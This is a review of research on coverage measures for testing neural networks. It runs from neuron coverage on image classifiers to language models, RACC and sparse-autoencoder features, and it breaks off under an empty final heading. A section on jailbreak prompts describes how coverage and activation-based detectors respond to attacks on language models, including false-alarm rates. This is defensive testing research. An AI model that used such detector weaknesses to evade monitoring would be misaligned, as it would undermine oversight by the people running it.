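Programmers test software to find faults and fix them. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it on the inputs it got wrong. Several groups have asked whether higher coverage leads to a more robust network, meaning one that is harder to fool with small changes to its inputs.

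Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from three attacks, giving 100 networks in total. They estimated robustness with two measures: the smallest change to an image that could alter a network's answer, and an upper limit on how quickly its outputs can change as the input changes.

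In a comparison of networks on the standard test images, NC had a weak negative correlation with the first estimate (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the second. Networks whose coverage changed more after retraining did not generally become more robust. The results also varied by type of network, and those for the GoogLeNet family were often the opposite of the others.

This comparison has little bearing on which test suites find more faults. Each set of networks was run on the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. An engineer can change such differences by rescaling neurons, without altering what the network does. The study is more relevant to Ashmore and Banks's proposal to choose the better-covered of two networks that perform equally well. If anything, choosing by NC would have slightly favoured the less robust networks.

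In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained eight image classifiers ten times, each time adding to their training sets the 250 adversarial examples that raised coverage most. Coverage rose steadily, but robustness went up and down. Most of the correlations between coverage and measures of robustness were close to zero, and all were between −0.4 and 0.4.

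Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with PGD. DeepHunter uses coverage to choose among transformed images, while PGD is a gradient-based attack that repeatedly changes pixels to make a wrong answer more likely. PGD fooled the networks on 88.7% to 100% of images, compared with 61.7% to 94.4% for DeepHunter. DeepHunter also changed individual pixels much more, although Yan and colleagues admit this comparison is not ideal. Rotating a digit slightly can turn a white pixel black without making the digit harder to read.

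PGD still fooled the networks almost every time when Yan and colleagues limited how much an image could change the coverage. So an input can produce a wrong output without adding much coverage.

Retraining a network protected it mostly against the kind of image used to retrain it. The table gives the accuracy of three networks that read house numbers.

| Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
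|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | 91.6–94.3% | 77.7–84.5% | 0–1.1% |
| PGD images | 81.7–87.7% | 66.7–74.1% | 44.6–50.6% |

Training on the coverage-guided images improved accuracy on ordinary images by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, whereas PGD training lowered it. But one network trained on CIFAR-10 failed to recover from training on the coverage-guided images and ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues had no matching set of transformed images chosen without coverage, so they can't tell whether the coverage or the transformations caused the improvement.

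In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the earlier work on nine networks and four datasets, including higher-resolution images, and confirmed that gradient-based attacks found more errors. They then divided DeepHunter's images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, but the comparison isolates the effect of coverage better than the earlier ones did.

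In their replication, Yang and colleagues also restricted DeepHunter to transformations such as small changes in pixel values, and training on PGD images still didn't fix the errors it found. This casts doubt on Yan and colleagues' suggestion that PGD training fails to fix these errors because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images and PGD cannot. Coverage-guided testing may therefore find errors that gradient-based attacks miss, though this doesn't show that its coverage measure is responsible.

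### The case for NeuraL Coverage

Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but blame the older measures' focus on individual neurons. In one of their examples, two neurons in a digit classifier both become active on images of the digit 1. NC for those neurons then reaches its maximum, so images of the other nine digits can't raise it. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together, so it can keep rising as new digits appear.

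NLC's designers tested it on nine image and text networks, including both classifiers and generators. They report that NLC tracked how diverse test suites were and how well they revealed errors. Using NLC to guide test generation also produced more errors than using other measures, and those errors were more varied and looked more natural. This is the strongest favourable result for a measure computed from activations, although it comes from the designers' own tests.

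Error counts should be compared with care, because a search may keep more images when its coverage measure rises easily. A search that keeps an image in every round will usually collect more errors than one that rarely keeps any, even if its choices are no better. Comparison with a search that keeps the same number of transformed images at random would show how much NLC contributed.

Yuan and colleagues presented NLC at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review at the same conference in 2026, disputes parts of their case. It argues that NLC violates two basic principles of coverage, because adding a test can lower it and the order of the tests can change it. Both problems appeared in the earlier example with four neurons.

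The review also argues that NLC could make fuller use of the covariances between neurons. An invented example shows that NLC doesn't always reflect whether neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and vary independently, so their activations spread over a plane. The four entries in their covariance table are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so NLC is 2/4 = 0.5. If the two neurons instead always have identical activations with a variance of 0.5, their activations stay on a line, but all four entries are 0.5 and NLC is again 0.5.

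The review also questions the ranking of test suites that Yuan and colleagues used as the correct one. Any study of diversity faces this difficulty, because researchers need a correct ranking to check a measure against. For example, a researcher might assume that a suite with all ten digits is better than one with only two. A measure could match that ranking by responding only to the number of classes, and still fail to identify which of two suites with all ten digits exposes more faults.

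### Why the studies disagree

The answer depends largely on what researchers count as a fault. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, PGD fooled seven of the eight networks on at least 99.8% of images. When almost every image has an adversarial version, the number of faults in a suite depends mainly on how many images someone chose to attack and how strongly. The correlations then show whether coverage changes when images are attacked, but not whether it helps testers find weaknesses they don't yet know about.

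Wrong outputs may also share a cause. Suppose a driving network fails whenever the sun is low. A suite with 500 altered versions of one road scene in low sun could produce 500 errors, but an engineer would learn much more from five errors caused by five different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count wrong outputs without separating their causes, and say that earlier evaluations of coverage measures have the same limitation. A measure that rewards variety could score poorly on this count even if it helped testers find more kinds of fault.

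The studies also use coverage for different purposes. Chen and colleagues asked whether it could rank finished suites. Tools such as DeepHunter use coverage only to choose which of the latest images to keep and alter further, so it could help a search even if it ranks suites poorly. Conversely, surprise coverage could rank suites by their proportion of altered images without helping to generate useful new images.

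A coverage measure is no use for either purpose once it has reached its maximum. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the original training images for one digit classifier already gave 100% NC at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. No additional image could raise it, so a search that keeps only images that increase NC would have kept none at those thresholds.

Top-k neuron patterns have the opposite problem, because almost every image adds a new one. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary images added nearly as many patterns as adversarial ones. Between these extremes, the result depends on the threshold. In one of Harel-Canada and colleagues' networks, changing the threshold moved the result from −0.67 to 0.76.

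### What a fair test would control

A fair test would use one finished network and a large pool of inputs with known correct answers, including ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. The researchers would group the errors by likely cause, such as cyclists at dusk, and count each group once. They would then select one set of inputs to raise coverage and another of the same size at random. Both sets should contain the same proportion of each class, because different classes activate different neurons.

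In ordinary software, some researchers object to comparing test suites of equal size, because programmers write tests for particular purposes and the size follows from that. The objection is weaker for neural networks. A program can generate any number of images, but the tester often has to pay someone to label each one, so it is reasonable to ask which thousand to choose. Researchers who compare suites this way should deliberately select inputs for coverage, as a tester would, instead of relying on the small differences in coverage between random suites.

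To test this with generated tests, researchers should run two searches with the same starting images, transformations, limits and number of attempts, and give coverage feedback to only one. Both searches should produce the same number of tests for labelling. The researchers would also need to choose thresholds in advance, check that coverage can still rise, and repeat the experiment on several types of network. Yang and colleagues came closest to this when they compared images that raised coverage with images that did not, but they measured the quality of retrained networks rather than the number of distinct faults found.

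### Other uses for the measures

Ashmore and Banks proposed several uses for activation coverage that don't require it to predict faults. One is to compare training data with independent test data. Boundary and strong activation coverage suit this comparison because they measure how often the test data pushes neurons outside their training range. An engineer can conclude from a high figure that the two datasets differ, but not whether the difference matters. The datasets should be the same size, since Chen and colleagues found that adding ordinary images alone can raise k-multisection coverage by six percentage points. If the engineer mainly wants to compare diversity, the results of Yuan and colleagues support using NLC rather than NC.

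Evidence is weaker for using coverage to decide whether to collect more training data. When Yan and colleagues added images that raised coverage, robustness didn't steadily improve, and Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage in retraining on such images. But both groups used artificially altered images. New photographs that raise coverage, such as the first pictures of snow, might add information that a blurred version of an old photograph doesn't. An engineer could test this by retraining the network separately on new photographs that raise coverage and new photographs that don't, then comparing the results on fresh data.

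Coverage-guided tools generate inputs that networks get wrong, and in the house-number experiment, retraining on such inputs improved accuracy on ordinary images. An engineer can use these inputs without knowing whether coverage helped to find them. High coverage still wouldn't justify stopping the search, since Yan and colleagues could easily generate adversarial examples for networks that already had it.

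The remaining use is monitoring a system in operation for unusual activations. The best evidence for this comes from surprise, which rose strongly with the proportion of altered images on both driving networks. A monitor may also work where surprise coverage fails. On VGG-16, many adversarial examples had higher surprise values than ordinary images, but the values were so close together that they fell into very few buckets and barely raised coverage. A monitor would use each image's value directly, so it wouldn't matter that the values were close together. On ResNet-50, however, the values for adversarial and ordinary images were too similar for either method to work well.

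Speed could be another obstacle. Chen and colleagues needed about 0.7 seconds per image to measure density-based surprise for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, and more than 3 seconds per image for the distance-based version. On Dave, a smaller steering network, the density-based version took about 0.02 seconds per image, which would be fast enough to check dozens of frames a second.

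## Does activation coverage work for language models?

Activation coverage can usually be used to distinguish a varied set of texts from a repetitive one, but it rises almost as much when testers add harmless new text as when they add text the model gets wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). They believe theirs is the first study of traditional neuron coverage on transformers, although other groups had measured coverage on transformers in 2022 and 2024.

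### What counts as a neuron

A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of blocks, each with two main parts. In the attention part, several attention heads calculate how much each token draws on the others, and the block joins and mixes their outputs. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, expanding its list, applying a function similar to ReLU, and shrinking the list again.

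Encoder models such as BERT process a whole text at once, often to classify it. Decoder models such as Llama process each token using only earlier tokens as context, and generate text by predicting one token after another. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 process the input with an encoder and generate the output with a decoder.

Only the expanded feed-forward list consists of neurons in the sense used so far, that is, weighted sums followed by a simple function. Ren and colleagues also count the joined outputs of the attention heads, the mixed version of those outputs, and the final output of the feed-forward part. In BERT this makes 3,072 + 3 × 768 = 5,376 neurons per block, or 64,512 in all 12 blocks, of which 57% are neurons in the ordinary sense.

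*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) counts each activation separately at every position in the text, along with the attention weight between every pair of positions. For BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens, that comes to about 1.3 million activations and 2.4 million attention weights.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) count only the final outputs of the two parts of each block, which excludes the ordinary neurons. They also had to set the activation threshold at 0.1 for their smallest model and 50 for their largest, because activation sizes differed so much between models. A neuron coverage (NC) of 50% therefore means something different in each study.

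### Averaging over tokens

A text of 40 tokens gives each neuron 40 activations. Ren and colleagues average them, much as researchers average a feature map across an image. This reduces noise, saves computation and makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it discards the order of the activations.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on the word "not" and 0 on every other word. Its average is 0.75 in a four-word sentence that contains "not" once and 0.05 in a sixty-word paragraph that contains it once. At a threshold of 0.5, only the sentence covers the neuron, although the neuron responded equally strongly in both. The average is also the same whether "not" comes first or last. Many of the numbers that Ren and colleagues count can be negative, so an activation of 2 on one token and −2 on the next would average to zero.

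A language model produces text in sequence, and it may go wrong at only one point. If it writes nine correct sentences and then invents a reference in the tenth, an average of its activations over the whole text would barely reflect what happened when it invented the reference.

Sekhon and colleagues avoided averaging by keeping positions separate. To limit the computation, they learned which words and pairs of words mattered to the model's predictions and ignored the rest. They used the measure to filter automatically generated tests for BERT and a similar model, discarding each test that added no coverage. This made the test sets 64% smaller on average and raised the failure rate by an average of 13%. A random selection would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so the filter favoured failing tests.

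On sentences of the form "I used to think this, but now I think that", it removed 84.61% of the tests and raised the failure rate from 29.87% to 53.30%, which means it discarded nearly three-quarters of the failing tests. That does no harm if they were near-copies that exposed the same weakness, but the failure rate doesn't show whether they were. Treating positions separately can also make a trivial change look like a new test, because adding one word at the start of a sentence moves every later word to a new position.

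### Wrong or merely new

Ren and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama and T5. Four of the tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation. The researchers computed neuron, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage, as well as NeuraL Coverage (NLC) and its variant NLC+.

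The test for each classification task started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. Adding erroneous inputs to these texts raised nearly every coverage measure. On Llama-2, for example, boundary coverage rose from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on the attack. Early studies of image classifiers would have concluded from this increase alone that coverage detects errors.

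Ren and colleagues then made two altered versions of each text. One contained harmless noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged, and the other contained a similar alteration that made the answer wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model treat the questions as equivalent. Adding 5,000 of the harmless versions to the original texts shows how much coverage rises because the texts are new, and adding 5,000 of the error-causing versions instead shows whether wrong answers raise it further.

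The table gives the average rise in coverage for each type of model, where full coverage is 1.

| Measure | Decoder, noise | Decoder, errors | Encoder, noise | Encoder, errors | Encoder-decoder, noise | Encoder-decoder, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
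| k-multisection, 100 sections | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Boundary | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Strong activation | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

In decoder models, noise alone raised boundary coverage 98% as much as errors did. In encoder-decoder models, noise raised it more than errors did. NC at a threshold of 0.25 could hardly increase, since the original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons.

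Errors raised coverage by about 0.3 percentage points more than noise, averaged over all the measures and types of model. The abstract gives 0.32 and the results section 0.28, while the printed entries average about 0.23. This small difference may not come entirely from the errors, because the paper doesn't show that the attacks and the noise changed the texts by equal amounts.

Coverage did best with NC at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder models, where errors raised it by 0.041 and noise raised it by 0.019. Differences in strong activation and causality-aware coverage were also statistically significant for all three types of model. But it took 5,000 errors to produce the 0.041 rise, and a tester who sees coverage go up by 0.04 can't tell whether the new texts contain errors or just more harmless variety.

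The two versions of NLC did no better. The original NLC fell with either kind of text, and in decoder and encoder models, NLC+ rose more with noise than with errors.

### Variety and balance

Coverage did better at recognising varied test suites. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts, 5,000 slight variations on a small selection of them, and a larger set of variations on the same selection. A good measure should rank the originals first, the larger set of variations second and the smaller set last.

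On the classification tasks, the measures produced this order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model. Random ranking would produce it in about five or six. On translation and summarisation, they produced it in 18 of 22. Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage were right every time, while the two versions of NLC together were right in only 4 of 10 cases.

Size alone can't explain these results, because the larger set of variations had more texts than the originals but usually lower coverage. For Llama-2, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections was 87.5% on the originals, 83.8% on the larger set and 77.8% on the smaller one. Still, this is an easy test, because a tester could spot thousands of near-copies by comparing the texts, without running the model.

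In the second comparison, Ren and colleagues tested whether the balance between classes affects coverage. They used 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, for example, boundary coverage was 31.3% with 2,500 texts from one class, 32.7% with 5,000 from that class, and 45.0% with 5,000 from two classes.

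Nearly all the two-class figures are identical to those for the original 5,000 texts, which contained every class. This is odd because two of the four tasks have more than two classes. The figures may come only from the two tasks with only two classes. In any case, testers who already have class labels can count them. Coverage would be more useful for finding kinds of text that nobody has labelled, which the experiment didn't test.

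### Searching for new errors

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If a new text was harmless and raised coverage, the program kept it to alter further. Each search stopped after 10,000 new texts.

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 classification inputs | Time for guidance |
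|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract says that guidance increased the production of errors by 4.56%, while the introduction says 3.35%, which matches none of the results. The results show an increase of 4.56 percentage points (from 15.89% to 20.45%), but only when the search combined all three measures. NC alone added 0.15 points.

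BLEU measures how closely an output matches a reference text. On translation and summarisation, combined guidance lowered BLEU by 10.65% instead of 7.11%, but the search took more than two hours.

The extra errors may have come from altering texts repeatedly rather than from coverage. As the paper describes it, the baseline altered the initial texts at random, whereas the guided search could alter the same text many times. Repeated changes are more likely to change the model's answer, however the search selects which texts to keep. As with the tests of NLC on images, comparing the guided search with one that kept the same number of altered texts at random would show how much coverage contributed.

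Random search could also make up for its lower success rate by running longer. At 15.89%, it would need about 2,870 more inputs to find another 456 errors and match the guided search. The guided search took 265 seconds, so random search would have to produce and check about 11 texts a second to catch up in that time. A modern graphics card can run a model like BERT much faster than that.

### Jailbreak prompts

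A jailbreak prompt gets a model to produce something it should refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts activate different neurons than ordinary prompts do, using four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, where activations in these models can depend on all the earlier tokens.

One experiment started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 of another kind. Paraphrases of the ordinary prompts raised neuron coverage (NC) in the attention layers by an average of 3.16% of its original value. Plainly harmful requests raised it by 6.23%, and attack prompts by 15.23%. In the feed-forward layers, attack prompts raised it by only 2.96%.

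Attack prompts differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides their purpose, including their unusual templates and instructions. Paraphrases don't control for this, because they repeat requests that the suite already contains. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no safety training for an attack to bypass, yet attack prompts raised Pythia-12B's coverage by 24.07%, more than any other model's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may associate different neurons with different subjects, but they also mention the unusual templates. A better control would put harmless requests into the same templates.

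In a later study, *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used harmful prompts as the base suite instead. They measured coverage on three models with about 7 billion parameters and averaged the percentage changes in five measures, including NC and NLC. The table shows their results on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added to a harmful suite | SorryBench | ORBench |
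|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 8.75% | 7.90% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.60% | 12.89% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.56% | 43.26% |

Harmless prompts raised coverage most, probably because they were the least like what the suite already contained. Zhou and colleagues started with a suite of ordinary prompts, so in their study the jailbreaks were the unfamiliar ones. Both results fit the view that coverage responds to novelty rather than danger. NC was of little use here because it was already at least 99% before Wei and colleagues added anything. They had designed a rival measure based on safety concepts, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in the older ones, but the same pattern appeared in a 13-billion-parameter model.

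Activations can still help to detect attacks if a classifier is trained on them. Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small network to use these counts to label prompts as ordinary or attacks. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six sets of prompts, some of which contained kinds of attack absent from its training data.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. On Llama-2, the detector caught 97% of one set of attacks but wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary prompts from a familiar source and 8.6% from an unfamiliar one. At these rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 98 or 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The detector is a monitor rather than a coverage measure, because it judges each prompt separately and learns from labelled attacks.

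Zhou and colleagues repeated the coverage measurements as the models wrote their first ten tokens. In the three larger models, the difference between attack prompts and paraphrases shrank as the answer went on. The signal was therefore clearest at the end of the prompt, which suggests that it reflects the prompt more than the model's answer.

### What about frontier models?

Model size made little difference within the range these researchers tested. The measures that Ren and colleagues studied ranked varied suites correctly in 8 of 11 cases for BERT and 9 of 11 for both T5 and Llama. They ranked balanced suites correctly in 9 of 11 cases for BERT, 11 for T5 and 10 for Llama. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model that Zhou and colleagues tested, attack prompts raised NC by 10.05% and paraphrases raised it by 2.70%.

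Current frontier models are larger than these models and also do different work. Most of the tasks that Ren and colleagues used have two to four possible answers, whereas a frontier model may write thousands of tokens, call other programs and act on the results. That coverage can rank sets of short texts is weak evidence that it could rank tests of these longer tasks. Its poor response to errors seems more likely to extend to frontier models. A larger model might represent its own uncertainty more clearly, but NC would give the neurons involved no more weight than millions of others.

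The computing resources needed depend on the measure. A hypothetical model with 100 blocks, 16,384 numbers per token and feed-forward lists four times as long would have roughly 320 billion parameters and, by the definition that Ren and colleagues use, about 11.5 million neurons.

- NC needs one bit per neuron, or 1.4 megabytes, however many tests there are.
- NLC needs about 510 billion covariances, or 2 terabytes at four bytes each.
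- Keeping every activation for later analysis takes 23 megabytes per token at two bytes each, or 230 gigabytes for a single transcript of 10,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for just 8,000 prompts.

k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage cost more, because they also need each neuron's range on the training data. Ren and colleagues had training sets of 25,000 to 4.5 million examples for their tasks. Zhou and colleagues left these measures out because the full training data of a large language model is too big. Running a model on a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so finding the exact ranges would cost about a third as much as the original training. A sample would be cheaper, but rare activations missing from it would then count as corner cases.

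Outside testers can't make these measurements on a model whose weights are private. For developers, Ren and colleagues suggest measuring only a representative subset of layers or tokens, but they leave how to choose it to future work.

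## Are learned features better units of coverage than neurons?

Counting learned features can reveal gaps in a test suite that neuron coverage (NC) misses, but the coverage percentage depends heavily on the training of the tool that finds the features. If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, as in superposition, a tester could estimate those directions and count how many the tests activate. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler model trained on the first model's activations.

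### From activations to features

An SAE approximates a layer's activations, x, as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, which is the same for every input. The weight fᵢ is the activation of feature i. The SAE computes it from x much as a ReLU neuron would, so it is never negative. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons, but nearly all the weights are zero on any one input.

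Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

(squared distance between x and its approximation) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that counts the active features instead of adding up their activations. Another common design, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

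Whoever trains the SAE chooses the penalty and the size of the dictionary. In one study, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same layers of a small language model. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes some with a million features.

Feature coverage uses the same formula as NC, with features in place of neurons:

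feature coverage = (features with activation above δ on at least one test input) / (all features)

In the earlier example with six features and four neurons, one test with feature A and another with feature B gave 100% NC. With an SAE that had the right six directions, feature coverage would be 2/6, showing that four features were untested. Testing all six features one at a time would raise feature coverage to 100% but still miss the fault that appears when C and D occur together.

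The SAE can also report the wrong features when several occur together. Suppose it detects each feature by adding the activations of that feature's two neurons and subtracting 1, which works whenever a feature occurs alone. When A and B occur together, all four neurons have an activation of 1, so the SAE reports all six features as active and a single test gives 100% feature coverage. A more selective SAE might report only two features, but it still couldn't distinguish A and B from C and D.

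*Less is Enough* (2026) uses an activation threshold to list the features missing from a dataset, then generates text to supply them. It proves that SAE features measure coverage exactly, whereas clusters of activations only approximate it. But the proof defines coverage by the SAE's own features, so it doesn't show that those features match anything the model uses.

Feature coverage can also reach its maximum too easily, as NC does. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured how many features activated at least once as the set of prompts grew. Several SAEs for a model's first layer passed 99% coverage with about 2¹⁴ prompts (16,384, although the paper equates this with 8,000). Coverage was lower in deeper layers, partly because some features activate very rarely or never. A feature that no text can activate lowers the score permanently, and the tester can't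 easily distinguish it from a feature that needs an unusual test.

### Important neurons

An older proposal keeps neurons but counts only those that contribute most to the output. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, start from the network's score for its answer and divide it among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeat this back through the network. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. A neuron k in the later layer passes its relevance back to neuron j in proportion to what j contributed:

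relevance passed from k to j = (relevance of k) × (aⱼ × wⱼₖ) / (sum of a × w over all neurons that feed into k)

Here aⱼ is neuron j's activation and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. Suppose an output of 3 comes from two neurons, one with activation 0.5 and weight 4, and one with activation 1 and weight 1. The first has a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of 1, although the second is twice as active.

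The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the neurons with the highest totals. It then groups each of these neurons' training activations into clusters. Coverage is the share of possible combinations, taking one cluster from each neuron, that the tests reach. Six neurons with three clusters each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, while twelve have 531,441, so testers can include only a few neurons.

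Selecting neurons by relevance removes much of the arbitrariness of neuron coverage. Rescaling a neuron leaves its relevance unchanged, and an unused neuron has a relevance of zero. But an important neuron can still respond to several unrelated features. Adding up relevance over the training data also favours neurons that matter often, so the method may leave out one that matters only in a rare emergency.

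Gerasimou and colleagues tested the measure on networks for digits, CIFAR-10 images and driving. They report that coverage differed between the original test images and adversarial examples. Like the early evidence for neuron measures, this shows only that coverage changes on adversarial examples.

### Concepts learned from harmful prompts

RACC, the measure that Wei and colleagues designed for testing language models with jailbreak prompts, has a narrower aim than an SAE. It looks only for directions that distinguish one harmful prompt from another. They set three requirements for a good measure:

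- Rephrased copies of existing prompts should add little coverage.
- Harmless prompts should add little coverage.
- Successful jailbreaks should add more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts do.

The tester first collects a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of harm to be tested, and records the model's activations on them in layers 15 to 18 of 32. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds 64 directions in each layer. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the others. RACC treats each direction as a safety concept and measures how far a new prompt lies along it:

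fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction of concept j. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with an average of (1, 2), and a prompt produces (4, 7). The difference from the average is (3, 5). For a concept with direction (0.6, 0.8), the prompt's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, which is above the default threshold of 5.

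The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so the same prompt could equally well score −5.8. Wei and colleagues describe the score as a magnitude, which suggests ignoring the sign, but their printed formula keeps it.

The tester then computes six measures from the scores, several of them modelled on neuron measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | concepts above the threshold on at least one prompt |
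| Top-k feature coverage | concepts among the k strongest on at least one prompt (k = 2) |
| Feature intensity coverage | levels of intensity reached, out of 10 for each concept |
| Semantic cluster coverage | clusters of calibration prompts, out of 32, that are the nearest cluster to at least one test prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | pairs of concepts above a lower threshold on the same prompt |
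| Cluster boundary coverage | clusters with at least one test prompt that is nearest to them but still far from their centre |

Pairwise coverage is the closest to what is needed for the six-feature example, because it measures whether two concepts have occurred together. 64 concepts form 2,016 pairs, which is far more manageable than the number of pairs in a large SAE dictionary.

Wei and colleagues tested the six measures on the same models and prompts as the neuron measures, with these average increases:

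| Prompts added to a harmful suite | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 11.02% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.74% | 6.74% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 2.68% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 17.89% |

RACC meets all three requirements in these averages. The neuron measures rose by 7.77% and 21.65% with the rephrased copies, and rose most with harmless prompts. RACC's advantage is clearest there, but it separates jailbreaks from ordinary harmful prompts less well. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC's coverage in Vicuna-7B by 7.63%, and additional harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%.

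RACC was also better than the neuron measures at selecting useful prompts from a pool in which half were rephrased copies or harmless. After RACC had picked half of the pool, about 70% of its choices on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench were useful, compared with 25% and 38% for the neuron measures. The neuron measures did worse than random selection, which would average 50%.

RACC gives higher coverage to test suites that include more of the harm categories it was calibrated on. Suites of 100 prompts from ten categories scored 52% higher than suites of the same size from two, while the neuron measures barely changed. But when Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on only two categories, a suite drawn from two other categories scored 25% lower than one drawn from the calibration categories.

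The RACC paper presents this drop as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. The drop also shows the method's main limitation, which is that RACC, unlike code coverage, doesn't help testers notice what they forgot. If a tester forgot to include a category of harm in the calibration prompts, tests of that category would score lower, and the tester might discard them.

Some details are also reasons for caution. Wei and colleagues give example prompts for only five of the 64 directions. Those five have recognisable themes, such as deception, weapons and self-harm, but the weaker directions may be less meaningful because 100 prompts is a small sample for estimating 64 directions. On Qwen, the original harmful prompts already covered at least 99% of the individual concepts at the default threshold, so coverage could hardly increase.

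In Vicuna-7B, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage the most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts together, which form 276 pairs. Harmless prompts add little coverage on average, but an individual one can still score very highly under RACC.

Wei and colleagues say that it remains an open question whether the method works on models much larger than those they tested.

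### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE needs no list of harms, so it could in principle reveal a kind of input that the tester hadn't thought of. Whether it does depends on how much of the model's activity its dictionary captures. SAE developers usually report the share of variance explained, which is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the SAE's approximation reproduces.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the percentage of variance an SAE explains can be very misleading. Language models often have a few enormous activations that depend little on the input's content. These can make 70% to 99.9% of a layer's variance lie along a single direction. Suppose that direction holds 99% of the variance, and the SAE reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The SAE would still explain 99.7% of the total.

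In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they measured, standard SAEs missed 12% to 33% of that remaining variance. A test suite could therefore activate every feature in an SAE while important differences between inputs remained in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce. Feature coverage would not reveal this, because it measures only the share of the SAE's own features that the tests activate.

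### Dictionaries that disagree

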